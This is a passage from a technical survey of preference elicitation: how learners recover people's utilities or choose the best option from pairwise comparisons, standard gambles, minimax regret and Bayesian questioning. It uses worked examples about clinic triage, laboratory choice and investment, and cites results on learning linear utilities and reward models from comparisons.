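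It could have avoided this by comparing the minor complaints with the middle patient. Eight minor complaints together matter less than that one patient, so each of their gaps must be less than an eighth of the middle gap. Since the middle gap is at most 0.375, the 22 patients with minor complaints have a combined gap of no more than about 1.03, which is less than the 1.25 that the other rule is sure to gain.

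To avoid such losses in general, Bhatia and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the answers to all k-comparisons of the sampled cases. The learner keeps every utility function that fits the answers and chooses the rule, or random mixture of rules, with the smallest worst-case regret. This criterion is close to the one Lazzati and Metelli use to measure how uninformative a set of answers is. The estimator is nearly the best possible for each problem, not just for the hardest ones. Its regret depends on how much the learner could lose by acting on one of the remaining utility functions when another is true, so there is no regret if they all favour the same rule.

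But the estimator needs on the order of nᵏ questions, which is 10³² for 100 patients and k = 16, so it is useful mainly as a benchmark for other methods. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether a learner could get the same guarantee with far fewer questions. Choosing comparisons that help distinguish between the remaining candidate rules, as in the example, seems like a natural place to start.

### Comparing classifiers by their errors

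At the extreme, a person compares whole decision rules. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) makes this practical by summarising each rule in a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rule makes each kind of correct and incorrect decision. In the paper's example, a doctor compares two classifiers for diagnosing cancer. Each matrix gives the shares of patients with cancer who are flagged (true positives) or missed (false negatives), and of healthy patients who are flagged (false positives) or cleared (true negatives), all as fractions of the whole patient group. The aim is to find the doctor's *metric*, the formula by which she implicitly scores a classifier.

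In the simplest version, the metric is a weighted sum:

score = a × (true negatives) + (1 − a) × (true positives)

This amounts to assuming that all cancer patients have the same utility gap, 1 − a, and that all healthy patients have the same gap, a. Only a is unknown, so the learner needs very few questions. If a patient has cancer with probability p, flagging them gains (1 − a)p on average and clearing them gains a(1 − p). Flagging is at least as good as clearing when p ≥ a, so the best classifier flags everyone whose probability of cancer is a or more. Finding the doctor's weights is therefore the same as finding her preferred threshold.

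The learner searches for the best threshold with a form of bisection. As the threshold increases, the score rises to a single peak and then falls. The learner takes five evenly spaced thresholds, including the two ends of the range, and asks the doctor to compare each with the next. The four answers show which half of the range contains the peak, and the learner repeats the process on that half. To get within ε of the best threshold, the learner needs O(log 1/ε) questions, and Hiranandani and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on this rate. With a range from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the search takes five rounds, or at most twenty questions, regardless of the number of patients.

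This is far fewer than Comptron's 496, but the method depends on patients in the same class being interchangeable. In the clinic, ankle and throat patients both belong to the class that can wait, yet their gaps are 0.3 and 0.1. If one rule wrongly admitted all the ankle patients and another wrongly admitted all the throat patients, their confusion matrices would be identical, so comparing them could not show that the first rule loses three times as much utility. The method also needs good estimates of each patient's probability of having the disease.

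Metric elicitation assumes less than Comptron in one respect, because it does not always need utilities to add up across cases. Hiranandani and colleagues extend it to metrics that are ratios of two weighted sums, such as the F-measure, which combines the share of sick patients the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. With such a metric, the value of classifying one more patient correctly depends on how the classifier does on the others.

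The learner then has to search for the worst classifier as well as the best. The recovered metric can have badly wrong weights and still score classifiers in much the same way as the true metric. In one simulation with real data, the true weights on true positives and true negatives in the numerator were 0.8 and 0.2, while the method returned 0.23 and 0.77. The recovered metric was still roughly a constant multiple of the true one across the classifiers tested.

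*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the approach to more than two classes and to metrics that trade accuracy against fairness between groups. The thesis also covers metrics with squared terms, the subject of *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020). The learner approximates such a metric with a weighted sum in each small region and combines the results.

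### A trial with ten people

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tested whether people can compare confusion matrices at all. Ten people aged 25 to 28 saw pairs of breast cancer classifiers and chose one from each pair. A flow chart and a bar chart showed each classifier's results for 100 patients. After the search settled on a metric, the participants answered fifteen more questions about random pairs, without knowing that these were a check.

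The ten people's metrics differed widely. For one person, missing a cancer was about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and for two others it was about 31 times as bad. The metrics predicted between 87% and 100% of the answers to the check questions for nine people, and 73% for the tenth.

These figures are hard to interpret because there was no baseline, as Ali and colleagues point out. Everyone agreed that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, so a fixed metric that puts more weight on missed cancers might have predicted many of the answers too. It would be useful to know how well one participant's metric predicted another's choices.

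In interviews afterwards, no participant could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was, but they agreed that comparing two matrices was easier than putting a number on how bad each error was. Ali and colleagues take this as support for the method, and it does suggest that people can answer such questions without having a ratio in mind. But it doesn't show whether participants already held the ratio the method found or worked it out as they went along. Participants also said that a description of the consequences of each kind of error would have made the choices easier, so some may have been guessing at facts about cancer as well as expressing preferences.

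### Do the questions make sense?

Ali and colleagues in effect asked 100-comparisons, with a hundred patients and two decisions for each. These were manageable because the participants saw a few totals instead of a hundred separate patients. Comptron's questions can be shortened in the same way, since the nurse only has to think about two types of patient and how many there are of each.

Health economists ask much the same thing in person trade-offs. According to *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, the method was originally called "Equivalence of Numbers" and is widely used to estimate the social value of health gains. For *Trading people versus trading time*, researchers recruited members of the public at places including an airport and a laundromat, and asked them such questions about paraplegia, severe shortness of breath and moderate leg pain.

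The procedure in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* resembles Comptron's. Respondents found it difficult to state directly how many patients would make two programmes equally good, so the researchers began with a choice between two programmes for 100 people each and narrowed down the number by bisection.

Comptron's early questions can also be reduced to smaller ones. If utilities add up, comparing eight earache patients with four chest patients is the same as comparing two with one, and comparing eight with two is the same as comparing four with one. Only the third question in the example, eight against three, cannot be reduced. In general, round t needs fewer than 2ᵗ⁺¹ patients, so the learner can start with small questions and stop when they become too hard.

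This shortcut gives a simple test of whether utilities add up for the person answering. A nurse who answers differently for two earache patients and one chest patient than for eight earache patients and four chest patients is either making a mistake or not adding utilities. In a waiting room with one doctor, she would have a good reason not to add them. The doctor cannot see twelve patients at once, and someone having a heart attack could die while eight earache patients are seen first. It would probably be better to ask her about patients who come in on different days, so that no decision affects another patient's wait.

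Rewording the question will not help if she cares about how benefits are spread between people. She might prefer a large benefit for one patient to small benefits for many that add up to more. In *Does it matter whose opinion we seek*, interviewers asked person trade-offs and also put separate questions to respondents to estimate how averse they were to inequality. Comptron has no parameter for this, so a nurse's dislike of inequality would distort the gaps.

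Repeated copies of a case are another difficulty. The learner treats two patients with the same record as the same case. "Eight patients like this one" makes sense for earaches but less sense for a patient with an unusual history, and the nurse may imagine eight people who differ in ways that matter. Comptron also uses the same reference case in all its bisections, so if the nurse overrates the danger of chest tightness by half, every other gap will come out at about two thirds of its proper size relative to the largest. More questions of the same kind will not reveal the error.

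Bhatia and colleagues warn that questions with a larger k may produce more biased and noisier answers, and they leave the matter for future work. Their guarantee for noisy answers assumes that the probability of a wrong answer stays below some fixed level under one half for every question. This may not hold if people get worse at answering as k grows, and beyond some point a larger k could make the chosen rule worse. That point cannot be derived from the theory, because it depends on how people judge groups of patients.

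## Preference elicitation with gambles and minimax regret

A question about eleven patients is hard partly because the nurse has to picture all eleven. Decision analysts have an older way to learn about the sizes of utilities, using questions that involve only one patient and a probability.

### The standard gamble

Suppose again that the clinic can see a patient with chest tightness now (utility 1.0), send her to observation (0.6), or have her wait (0.1). The nurse can either send her to observation or put her in a queue where she sees a doctor at once with probability p and otherwise waits. This choice between a certain intermediate outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is called a *standard gamble*.

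Boutilier describes two ways to ask this question. The nurse can name the p that would make the two options equally good, or the learner can fix p and ask which option she prefers. He calls a question with a fixed p a bound query, because the answer gives an upper or lower bound on the utility of the certain outcome. A bound query is a pairwise comparison. It yields much less information than an exact p, but it is easier to answer.

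If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the queue has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. So if the nurse prefers observation to the queue, observation must have a utility above p. Its true utility on this scale is (0.6 − 0.1) / (1.0 − 0.1), or about 0.556, which the learner can find by bisection on p.

| p | The nurse prefers | Utility of observation lies between |
|---|---|---|
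| 0.5 | observation | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | the queue | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | the queue | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.563 | the queue | 0.5 and 0.563 |
| 0.531 | observation | 0.531 and 0.563 |
| 0.547 | observation | 0.547 and 0.563 |
| 0.555 | observation | 0.555 and 0.563 |

Every answer halves the range, so seven answers leave a range of 1/128, or about 0.008.

The learner may not need all seven answers. The question with p = 0.5 is enough to settle the earlier choice between two second-best decisions and a mix of the best and the worst, which rankings could not settle. Its answer shows whether the middle utility is more than halfway from the worst to the best, and if it is, the two second-best decisions are better.

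### Why gambles fix the scale

The bisection assumes that the nurse judges a gamble by its expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions behaves as if they judged gambles this way. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) lists the conditions as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

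Completeness means that the person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if she prefers a to b and b to c, she also prefers a to c. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability could offset them. It guarantees that some p makes the standard gamble as good as the certain outcome. Independence means that if she prefers a to b, she also prefers a gamble with a 50% chance of a to one with a 50% chance of b when the other 50% is the same in both.

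The theorem also says that the utility function is unique apart from its origin and unit. To see why, suppose that two functions u and v both describe the nurse's preferences, and let p be the probability at which she finds outcome x exactly as good as the gamble. Under u, the utility of x is p × u(best) + (1 − p) × u(worst), and the same holds for v. Rearranging gives

[u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)] = p = [v(x) − v(worst)] / [v(best) − v(worst)]

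Since p depends only on her preferences, u and v must place x at the same fraction of the way from worst to best. They can therefore differ only in origin and unit.

Even questions that ask for approval instead of a comparison can recover this much. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies stakeholders who say only whether a lottery over several options meets their minimum standard. One stakeholder in the paper's example gives three options utilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 and accepts any lottery with an expected utility of at least 0.6. She rejects the third option by itself. She accepts a lottery between the first and third options if the first has at least a 50% chance, but accepts one between the second and third only if the second has a 100% chance.

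If the third option has utility 0 and her standard has utility 1, the other two utilities are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/1 = 1. These are the original numbers minus 0.2 and divided by 0.4, so the learner has recovered her utilities except for their origin and unit. With m options and utilities that are multiples of ε, the method of Choo and colleagues needs O(m log(1/ε)) questions for each stakeholder.

### Probabilities instead of copies

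Gambles about a single patient do not show how her utility gap compares with another patient's. With only two decisions, every patient's elicited gap is 1, as it was when the nurse rated each patient's options from 0 to 1.

The same problem comes up when the utility of a product is a sum over its features, as in Boutilier's example of a car. Gambles about colour alone put the colours on a scale from 0 to 1, and separate gambles do the same for doors and engine power. The analyst then needs gambles about whole cars to find the weights (0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the example) that put the three scales into a common unit. In the clinic, the cases correspond to the features and the utility gaps to the weights.

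The learner therefore needs gambles that involve more than one case. Suppose one patient is about to arrive, who has earache with probability 8/11 and chest tightness with probability 3/11. The nurse must say in advance whether the clinic should see this patient now or let them wait. Letting them wait is better if

8/11 × (earache gap) > 3/11 × (chest gap)

Multiplying both sides by 11 gives the Comptron algorithm's third question from earlier, about eight patients with earache and three with chest tightness. Any k-comparison is equivalent to a gamble in which one of the k patients arrives at random, so the probability of each case is its number of copies divided by k.

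In the worst-case example of Bhatia and colleagues, no 10-comparison could show whether the gap in case B was 0.935 or 0.984 times the gap in case A, because copies can only produce fractions with small denominators. A gamble with a 51% chance of B and a 49% chance of A can distinguish the two, because 0.51 × 0.984 is more than 0.49 and 0.51 × 0.935 is less. But a nurse seems unlikely to answer differently at 51% than at 50%. With gambles, the limit on precision is probably the smallest difference in probability that a person takes seriously, and no theorem gives that number.

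The nurse also has to reason differently about copies and gambles. With copies, all eleven patients arrive and she has to add up their utilities, but a dislike of inequality may get in the way. With a gamble, only one of them arrives, so nobody has to share a doctor, but she has to treat a probability of 8/11 as exactly 8/11. Asking her the same question both ways would be an easy check. If her answers differ, at least one of the two assumptions is wrong for her.

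### The pull of a sure thing

A standard gamble measures utility correctly only if people maximise expected utility using the stated probabilities. Psychologists have found that many people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which violates the independence axiom. Because of this *certainty effect*, going from a 90% chance to certainty tends to matter more to them than going from 50% to 60%.

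Since only one side of a standard gamble is certain, the effect always pushes the answers in the same direction. Suppose the nurse treats every probability below 1 as if it were a fifth smaller. She will find the queue as good as observation only when 0.8p = 0.556, at p = 0.694. The learner will record a utility of 0.694 for observation, which is much too high, and more questions of the same kind will lead to the same value.

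One reply is to compare two gambles, so that neither option is certain. The nurse chooses between a 50% chance that the patient is observed and a probability r that a doctor sees the patient at once. In either gamble, the patient otherwise waits. If she maximises expected utility, she is indifferent when r is half the utility of observation. The nurse who shrinks every probability by a fifth now does so in both gambles, so she is also indifferent at r = 0.278. Doubling this gives the correct utility of observation, 0.556.

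This works only if the nurse distorts the probabilities on both sides by the same proportion. Suppose she squares every probability instead, treating 0.5 as 0.25 and 0.9 as 0.81. A standard gamble and a comparison of two gambles then both give observation a utility of 0.745. Comparing two gambles removes the special weight on certainty but not other distortions of probability.

Wording can also change people's answers. Boutilier's slides include an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% preferred the certain programme, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

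This is a standard gamble with p = 1/3. Taken at face value, most answers imply that the utility of 200 survivors is above 1/3 under one wording and below 1/3 under the other. A bisection that started from either wording could end up in the wrong half of the range, and replacing the certain outcome with another gamble would not obviously help.

### Choosing before the utilities are known

Boutilier objects to classical standard gambles partly because they require more precision than people can give and more questions than most decisions need. He points out that a learner can often find the best decision without knowing the whole utility function. His course reading on how to do this is a 2006 article, written with Patrascu, Poupart and Schuurmans, about elicitation with the *minimax regret* criterion.

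As in the benchmark estimator of Bhatia and colleagues, the learner keeps the set U of utility functions that fit the answers so far and picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) builds up the definition in three steps:

- The *pairwise regret* of option a against option b is the largest value of u(b) − u(a) for any u in U.
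- The *maximum regret* of a is its largest pairwise regret against any available option.
- The *minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret of any option, and the learner recommends the option that achieves it.

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes the maximum regret as the loss if an adversary could pick the person's utility function from U. After each answer, the learner restricts the adversary's choice by removing the functions that conflict with the answer. The learner then recalculates the minimax regret and stops once it is small enough.

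For example, suppose the clinic has to choose a laboratory for its blood tests. The manager cares about speed and cheapness, each scored from 0 to 1, and her utility is

u = w × speed + (1 − w) × cheapness

where w is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. Laboratory A is fast but expensive, with scores of (0.8, 0.2), and laboratory B is slower but cheap, with (0.3, 0.9). Their utilities are 0.2 + 0.6w and 0.9 − 0.6w, so B is better than A by 0.7 − 1.2w. If the manager cares only about cheapness (w = 0), choosing A loses 0.7. If she cares only about speed (w = 1), choosing B loses 0.5. These are the two maximum regrets, so for now the learner recommends B.

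The learner then asks the manager to compare two imaginary laboratories, one with perfect speed and no cheapness, (1, 0), and one with the reverse, (0, 1). Their utilities are w and 1 − w, so her answer shows whether w is more than 0.5. If it is not, B is better than A by at least 0.1, and the learner can stop even though w could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If w is more than 0.5, the learner switches to A. The most A can then lose is 0.1, when w is just above 0.5. She can accept that or answer another question.

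With only two laboratories, it would be simpler to ask the manager which one she prefers. The method is meant for choices with too many options to show her. But adding even a third option changes the problem. Suppose laboratory C scores (0.5, 0.5), so its utility is 0.5 for every w.

| Laboratory | Maximum regret before any question | If w is at most 0.5 | If w is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
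| A (0.8, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B (0.3, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Before asking any questions, the learner would recommend C as a hedge, because C minimises the maximum regret. But C is never the best laboratory, since for every w either A or B has a utility of at least 0.55, and a single answer is enough to make the hedge unnecessary. Escamocher and colleagues' method would never recommend C, because it starts by discarding every option that is not optimal for any set of weights, as the person's favourite cannot be among them. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the learner may have to decide before it has asked enough questions.

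The learner could also have asked about real laboratories. The adversary's best reply to C is to set w to 0 and choose B, so the learner could ask the manager to compare C with B. If she prefers C, w is more than 2/3 and A is the best laboratory. If she prefers B, choosing B can lose at most 0.1. This question does as well as the one about imaginary laboratories, and the manager may find it easier to answer.

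The maximum regret was easy to calculate here because only the two ends of the range of w needed checking. With a linear utility function, the largest loss is always at a corner of the set of possible weights. But the number of corners can grow quickly with the number of criteria, and there may be millions of options.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) deals with agents that make a series of decisions, where each option is a whole policy. Its algorithm finds the best policy against the adversary's replies collected so far, then finds the reply that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until no reply gives the policy more regret than those already collected, at which point the policy is optimal. In practice this took few rounds, but finding each reply was slow because it required an integer variable for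 every state-action pair.

A learner that stops early may have to ask more questions if the options change later. Suppose the clinic knows only that w is at most 0.5 and has chosen B. A new laboratory then opens, with scores of (0.1, 1.0). It is better than B if w is less than a third, so the learner has to ask the manager more questions.

*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* and the work on transplants take different routes from here.

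*Learning Modulo Theories* (2015) describes a person's preferences as a combination of constraints. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* seeks utility weights that stay useful when donor supply or clinical practice changes, so it measures success by how close the estimated weights are to the true ones. In its simulations with six criteria and 20 randomly drawn sets of weights, its algorithm needed fewer questions than minimax regret, which the researchers had to adapt to this goal. This is some evidence about learning weights from answers, which the next section covers, but it is not evidence against using minimax regret to choose from a fixed list.

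### Asking the question with the highest expected value

Minimax regret considers every utility function in U, regardless of how likely each one is. A Bayesian learner instead assigns probabilities to these functions, updates the probabilities after each answer, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. It chooses questions mainly by their *expected value of information*, which is how much the answer would improve the recommendation on average.

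Suppose the learner's prior for w is uniform between 0 and 1. Laboratory B then has an expected utility of 0.6, while A and C each have 0.5. If the learner first asks about the two imaginary laboratories, it will choose either B, with an expected utility of 0.75, or A, with 0.65, depending on the answer. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 0.70, and the question raises expected utility by 0.10. Asking the manager to choose between A and B directly raises it slightly more, by about 0.104. No question could raise it further, because the answer to this one always reveals the best laboratory.

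The initial probabilities can matter a lot. Suppose most clinics care more about cost, and a Bayesian learner is 95% sure that w is below 0.5. The question about the imaginary laboratories is then worth only 0.01, and the learner might reasonably recommend B without asking the manager anything. A minimax-regret learner would still recommend C before asking, because w = 1 is possible, however unlikely. If this clinic is unusual, the Bayesian learner's recommendation could be up to 0.5 worse for it than the best option.

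Other people's utilities are one source of such expectations. Boutilier's slides describe 1998 work by Chajewska, Getoor, Norman and Shahar on decisions about prenatal testing. They had 55 usable utility functions from earlier interviews, each covering 22 outcomes. Only four of the 18 testing strategies were useful for anyone in the database. The researchers therefore grouped people for whom the same strategy was close to optimal, and built a short series of questions to place a new patient in one of the groups. Two patients could be in the same group even if they disagreed about many outcomes, as long as using one patient's utilities to choose the other's strategy would lose little utility.

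Bayesian learners also handle mistaken answers better. Suppose the manager's true w is 0.9, but she misreads the question and picks the cheap imaginary laboratory. A minimax-regret learner rules out every w above 0.5 and recommends B. It calculates a maximum regret of 0, but the true loss is 0.38, and no later answer can restore the correct weight. A Bayesian learner that starts with all values of w equally likely and assumes one answer in ten is wrong still gives a 10% probability to w being above 0.5. It would recommend B too, but later answers could change its recommendation.

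Escamocher and colleagues describe Bayesian methods as too slow for many real-time uses, whereas a minimax-regret learner only has to shrink a set of possible utilities. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* adds that Bayesian methods' performance depends on modelling choices, including the initial probabilities and the assumed pattern of errors, and that they generally offer no worst-case guarantee.

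Escamocher and colleagues propose an approach in between. They count how many of the person's answers each set of weights contradicts, and keep the sets with the fewest contradictions or close to the fewest. This needs no initial probabilities, and one wrong answer does not permanently rule out the true weights.

### Where to place the next gamble

When outcomes are amounts of money, the learner has to find a curve that gives the utility of every amount. Bisection estimates one point on the curve at a time, so the learner also has to decide which point to ask about next.

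Chen and colleagues propose the *maximum utility split* for choosing queries. They set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, and assume that utility increases with money, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and that the slope of the utility curve never exceeds a limit L. The learner keeps every curve that fits these assumptions and the answers so far. It finds the amount whose utility is most uncertain, then asks the person to choose between receiving that amount for sure and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes. It sets the probability of the best outcome to the midpoint of the amount's possible utilities, so that either answer halves the uncertainty at that amount.

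Suppose the best outcome is $100,000 and L is 10. Before any questions, the utility of $10,000 could be anything from 0.1 to 1, the widest range of any amount. The learner therefore offers a choice between $10,000 for certain and a 55% chance of $100,000. The older *random utility split* picks the certain amount at random. If it picked $70,000, whose utility must be between 0.7 and 1, the choice would be between $70,000 for certain and an 85% chance of $100,000.

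In Chen and colleagues' example, the person would take the certain amount in both questions. Asking about $10,000 reduces the area between the highest and lowest possible curves from 0.45 to 0.225, while asking about $70,000 reduces it only to 0.375.

Chen and colleagues prove that the possible curves converge on the true one. After about m questions, the largest error is less than 40L log₂(m)/m. No error can be more than 1, so with L = 10 the bound is uninformative until m reaches roughly 4,900, which is more questions than a realistic questionnaire would have. The evidence that the method works in practice comes from simulations.

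In a comparison over 50 questions, the maximum utility split narrowed the range of possible curves faster than the random utility split, its variant the *random relative utility split* (which also picks the gamble's two outcomes at random), and a polyhedral method that starts from a few points on the curve chosen by the analyst. The random relative utility split did badly partly because its first 21 questions did not lower the highest curve. The polyhedral method's results depended heavily on its starting points.

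They also used market data from 2020 to 2023 to simulate an automated investment adviser that asked a client one question every four weeks and then invested in five funds and cash. The table shows the root mean square difference, in percentage points, between the portfolio's weekly returns and those of a portfolio chosen with the client's true utility function. These figures were calculated from the published mean squared errors.

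| Questions answered | Maximum utility split | Random utility split | Random relative split | Polyhedral, first starting points | Polyhedral, second starting points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 1.88 | 2.07 | 1.73 | 1.56 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.69 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.28 |
| 44 | 0.59 | 1.24 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.05 |

The maximum utility split came closer with 11 answers than any competing method did with 44. It was slower than the random methods, taking about 250 seconds to generate 40 questions, compared with 4 seconds for the random utility split. The polyhedral method took between 18 minutes and almost two hours.

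These are large differences, but the simulated client never made a mistake, always maximised expected utility, and had a single true utility function that satisfied all the assumptions. The table also measures how similar the returns were, not how much utility the client lost. Chen and colleagues did not include minimax regret in the comparison. Minimax regret might select quite different questions, since the amount whose utility is most uncertain may have no effect on which portfolio is best.

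With real clients, the certainty effect would be a concern, because every question offers a guaranteed amount. The learner could avoid this by halving the chances in both options. Instead of a guaranteed $10,000 or a 55% chance of $100,000, it would offer a 50% chance of $10,000 or a 27.5% chance of $100,000, with nothing otherwise. A client who maximises expected utility would give the same answer.

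## Predicting answers, recovering utilities and finding the best option

Minimax regret suits a learner that chooses only once from a fixed list. But a recommender system may only need to predict which of two films someone would pick, and an analyst who expects new options later may want the utility function itself. For the clinic manager choosing a laboratory, the three goals are as follows.

| Goal | What the learner has to work out | Measure of success |
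|---|---|---|
| Predicting answers | Which of two new laboratories she would prefer | Share of new pairs it gets wrong |
| Recovering utilities | The weights she puts on speed and cheapness | Distance between the estimated and true weights |
| Finding the best option | Which laboratory on the list has the highest utility | Regret |

Ge and colleagues study prediction and recovery for linear utilities. Each option x has m features φ₁(x), …, φₘ(x) between 0 and 1, and its utility is

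u(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The manager's utility function has this form, with m = 2.

### Predicting the next answer

The difference in features between two options is Δ = φ(x′) − φ(x). A person who makes no mistakes prefers x′ to x when w·Δ, the weighted sum of these differences, is positive. For example, going from laboratory B (0.3, 0.9) to laboratory A (0.8, 0.2) gives Δ = (0.5, −0.7).

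The answer therefore depends only on Δ. The points where w·Δ = 0 form a line through the origin, or a hyperplane if there are more than two features, and the person's answer shows which side Δ is on. Each side is a half-space, so predicting answers to comparisons is the same problem as learning a half-space from labelled points, which learning theorists solved long ago.

From this, Ge and colleagues obtain a bound on the number of random pairs. To be wrong about at most a share ε of new pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs

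O((m + log(1/δ)) / ε)

answers. With six features and ε = δ = 0.05, the expression inside the O is about 180, which leaves out an unknown constant. The number grows only in proportion to the number of features.

The bound holds for any distribution of pairs, as long as the new pairs come from the same distribution as the old ones. This can be a problem if the learner uses its predictions to make a decision.

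### Perfect predictions and unknown weights

Suppose one laboratory in every pair the manager sees is both faster and cheaper than the other. She always picks that one, so the learner can predict all her answers without asking anything. But her answers fit every possible weighting of speed and price, so the learner can't infer her weights from them.

Ge and colleagues use data like these to prove that recovering the weights from random pairs can be impossible, even without noise. A manager who cares only about speed has weights (1, 0), and one who cares only about cheapness has weights (0, 1). Both give the same answers, so the learner must return the same estimate for both, however many such pairs it asks about. The two sets of weights are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 (about 0.71) away from one of them.

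The answers also don't help the learner choose between laboratories A and B, because A is faster and B is cheaper. A learner can predict answers perfectly and still have high regret if the decision depends on a comparison unlike those in the data.

These data are a worst case. If features were independent, one of two random laboratories would be better than the other on every feature half the time with two features, but only about 3% of the time with six. Most real data will therefore contain some trade-offs, although fewer if good features tend to go together. Whether the trade-offs are informative depends on luck. If one laboratory is 0.1 better than another on speed and 0.9 worse on cheapness, the manager's choice shows only whether her weight on speed is above 0.9.

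### Choosing the pairs

A learner that can construct its own pairs doesn't depend on which pairs it happens to be given. Ge and colleagues give an algorithm that narrows down the weights by bisection, one direction at a time.

1. The learner starts with the set of all possible weights.
2. It measures how far the set extends in one direction and finds the cut that divides this range in half.
3. It constructs two options for which w·Δ is positive on one side of the cut and negative on the other, and asks the person which option is better.
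4. It discards the half that conflicts with the answer, and repeats the last two steps until the set is at most 2ε/√(m − 1) wide in this direction.
5. It does the same in each of the other directions and returns the centre of the box that remains.

The weights add up to 1, so there are only m − 1 directions. Every point in the final box is within ε of its centre, so the error is at most ε.

Suppose the manager also cares about accuracy, and her weights on speed, cheapness and accuracy are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. To find out whether the weight on speed is more than t, the learner needs a pair with Δ = (1 − t, −t, −t), which makes w·Δ equal to w₁ − t. A slightly simplified version of the algorithm starts with the following three questions.

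| t | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Utilities | Weight on speed lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.20, 0.30 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.30, 0.15 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | (0.625, 0, 0) | (0, 0.375, 0.375) | 0.25, 0.225 | 0.375 and 0.5 |

The learner then does the same for cheapness, and the weight on accuracy is whatever is left.

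The algorithm needs O(m log(√m/ε)) questions. With six features and ε = 0.05, that is about five halvings in each of five directions, or 25 questions. If the questions used badly chosen random pairs instead, no number of them would be enough.

The drawback is that the learner has to invent the options. For text, it would have to write two summaries whose features differ by exactly the right amounts, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. But small errors do little harm. If the cut misses the middle by a tenth of the set's width, the answer still removes at least two fifths of the set.

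### When mistakes carry information

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about data that the learner did not choose. They assume that the person answers according to the *Bradley–Terry model*, a random utility model in which the probability of preferring x′ is

1 / (1 + e^(−w·Δ))

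The learner picks the weights ŵ that make the observed answers most likely. As Ge and colleagues restate the result, after n answers the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for some constant C:

√(average of (ŵ·Δ − w·Δ)² over the sampled pairs) ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ)) / n)

The left side is the typical error in the estimated utility difference between two options that the person has compared. It can be small even if the weights are wrong. For example, if speed and cheapness differ by the same amount d in every pair, then w·Δ = d whatever the manager's weights are.

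To recover the weights, the learner needs a set of pairs whose differences, taken together, are appreciable in every direction. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ΔΔᵀ must stay above a fixed positive number. The error in the weights then also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

This is consistent with the impossibility result because the two results make different assumptions about mistakes. Suppose one laboratory is faster than another by 0.8 and cheaper by 0.2. A manager who never errs always picks it, whatever her weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks it 55% of the time if she cares only about cheapness, 62% if she weights both equally, and 69% if she cares only about speed. The learner can therefore infer her weights from how often she picks the worse laboratory, but only if it knows exactly how the probability of a mistake depends on the utility difference, which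 is a strong assumption about people.

Zhu and colleagues also show that a learner with good estimates can still choose badly. If it picks the option with the highest estimated utility, that option may look good only because few comparisons bear on it. They propose a pessimistic learner, which considers all the weights that are plausible given the answers, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. This works if the data sufficiently cover the options that a good policy would choose.

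### Easier or harder than learning

Finding the best option sometimes takes much less information than learning the utilities. An early paper on this, *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2003), considers an auctioneer who uses rating queries about bundles to divide n items between bidders so that the total value is as high as possible. Suppose one bidder, a collector, will pay $100 for the whole set but at most $50 if anything is missing, and the other will pay at most $50 for any bundle. Then the auctioneer can give everything to the collector without finding out what the smaller bundles are worth to either bidder.

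Finding the best option can take far fewer questions than recovering the utilities. In another of the paper's examples, a bidder is satisfied with any bundle of at least a certain size, except for one secret bundle of exactly that size. With 20 items, identifying the secret bundle can take at least 167,960 questions, while dividing the items optimally between two such bidders takes about eight.

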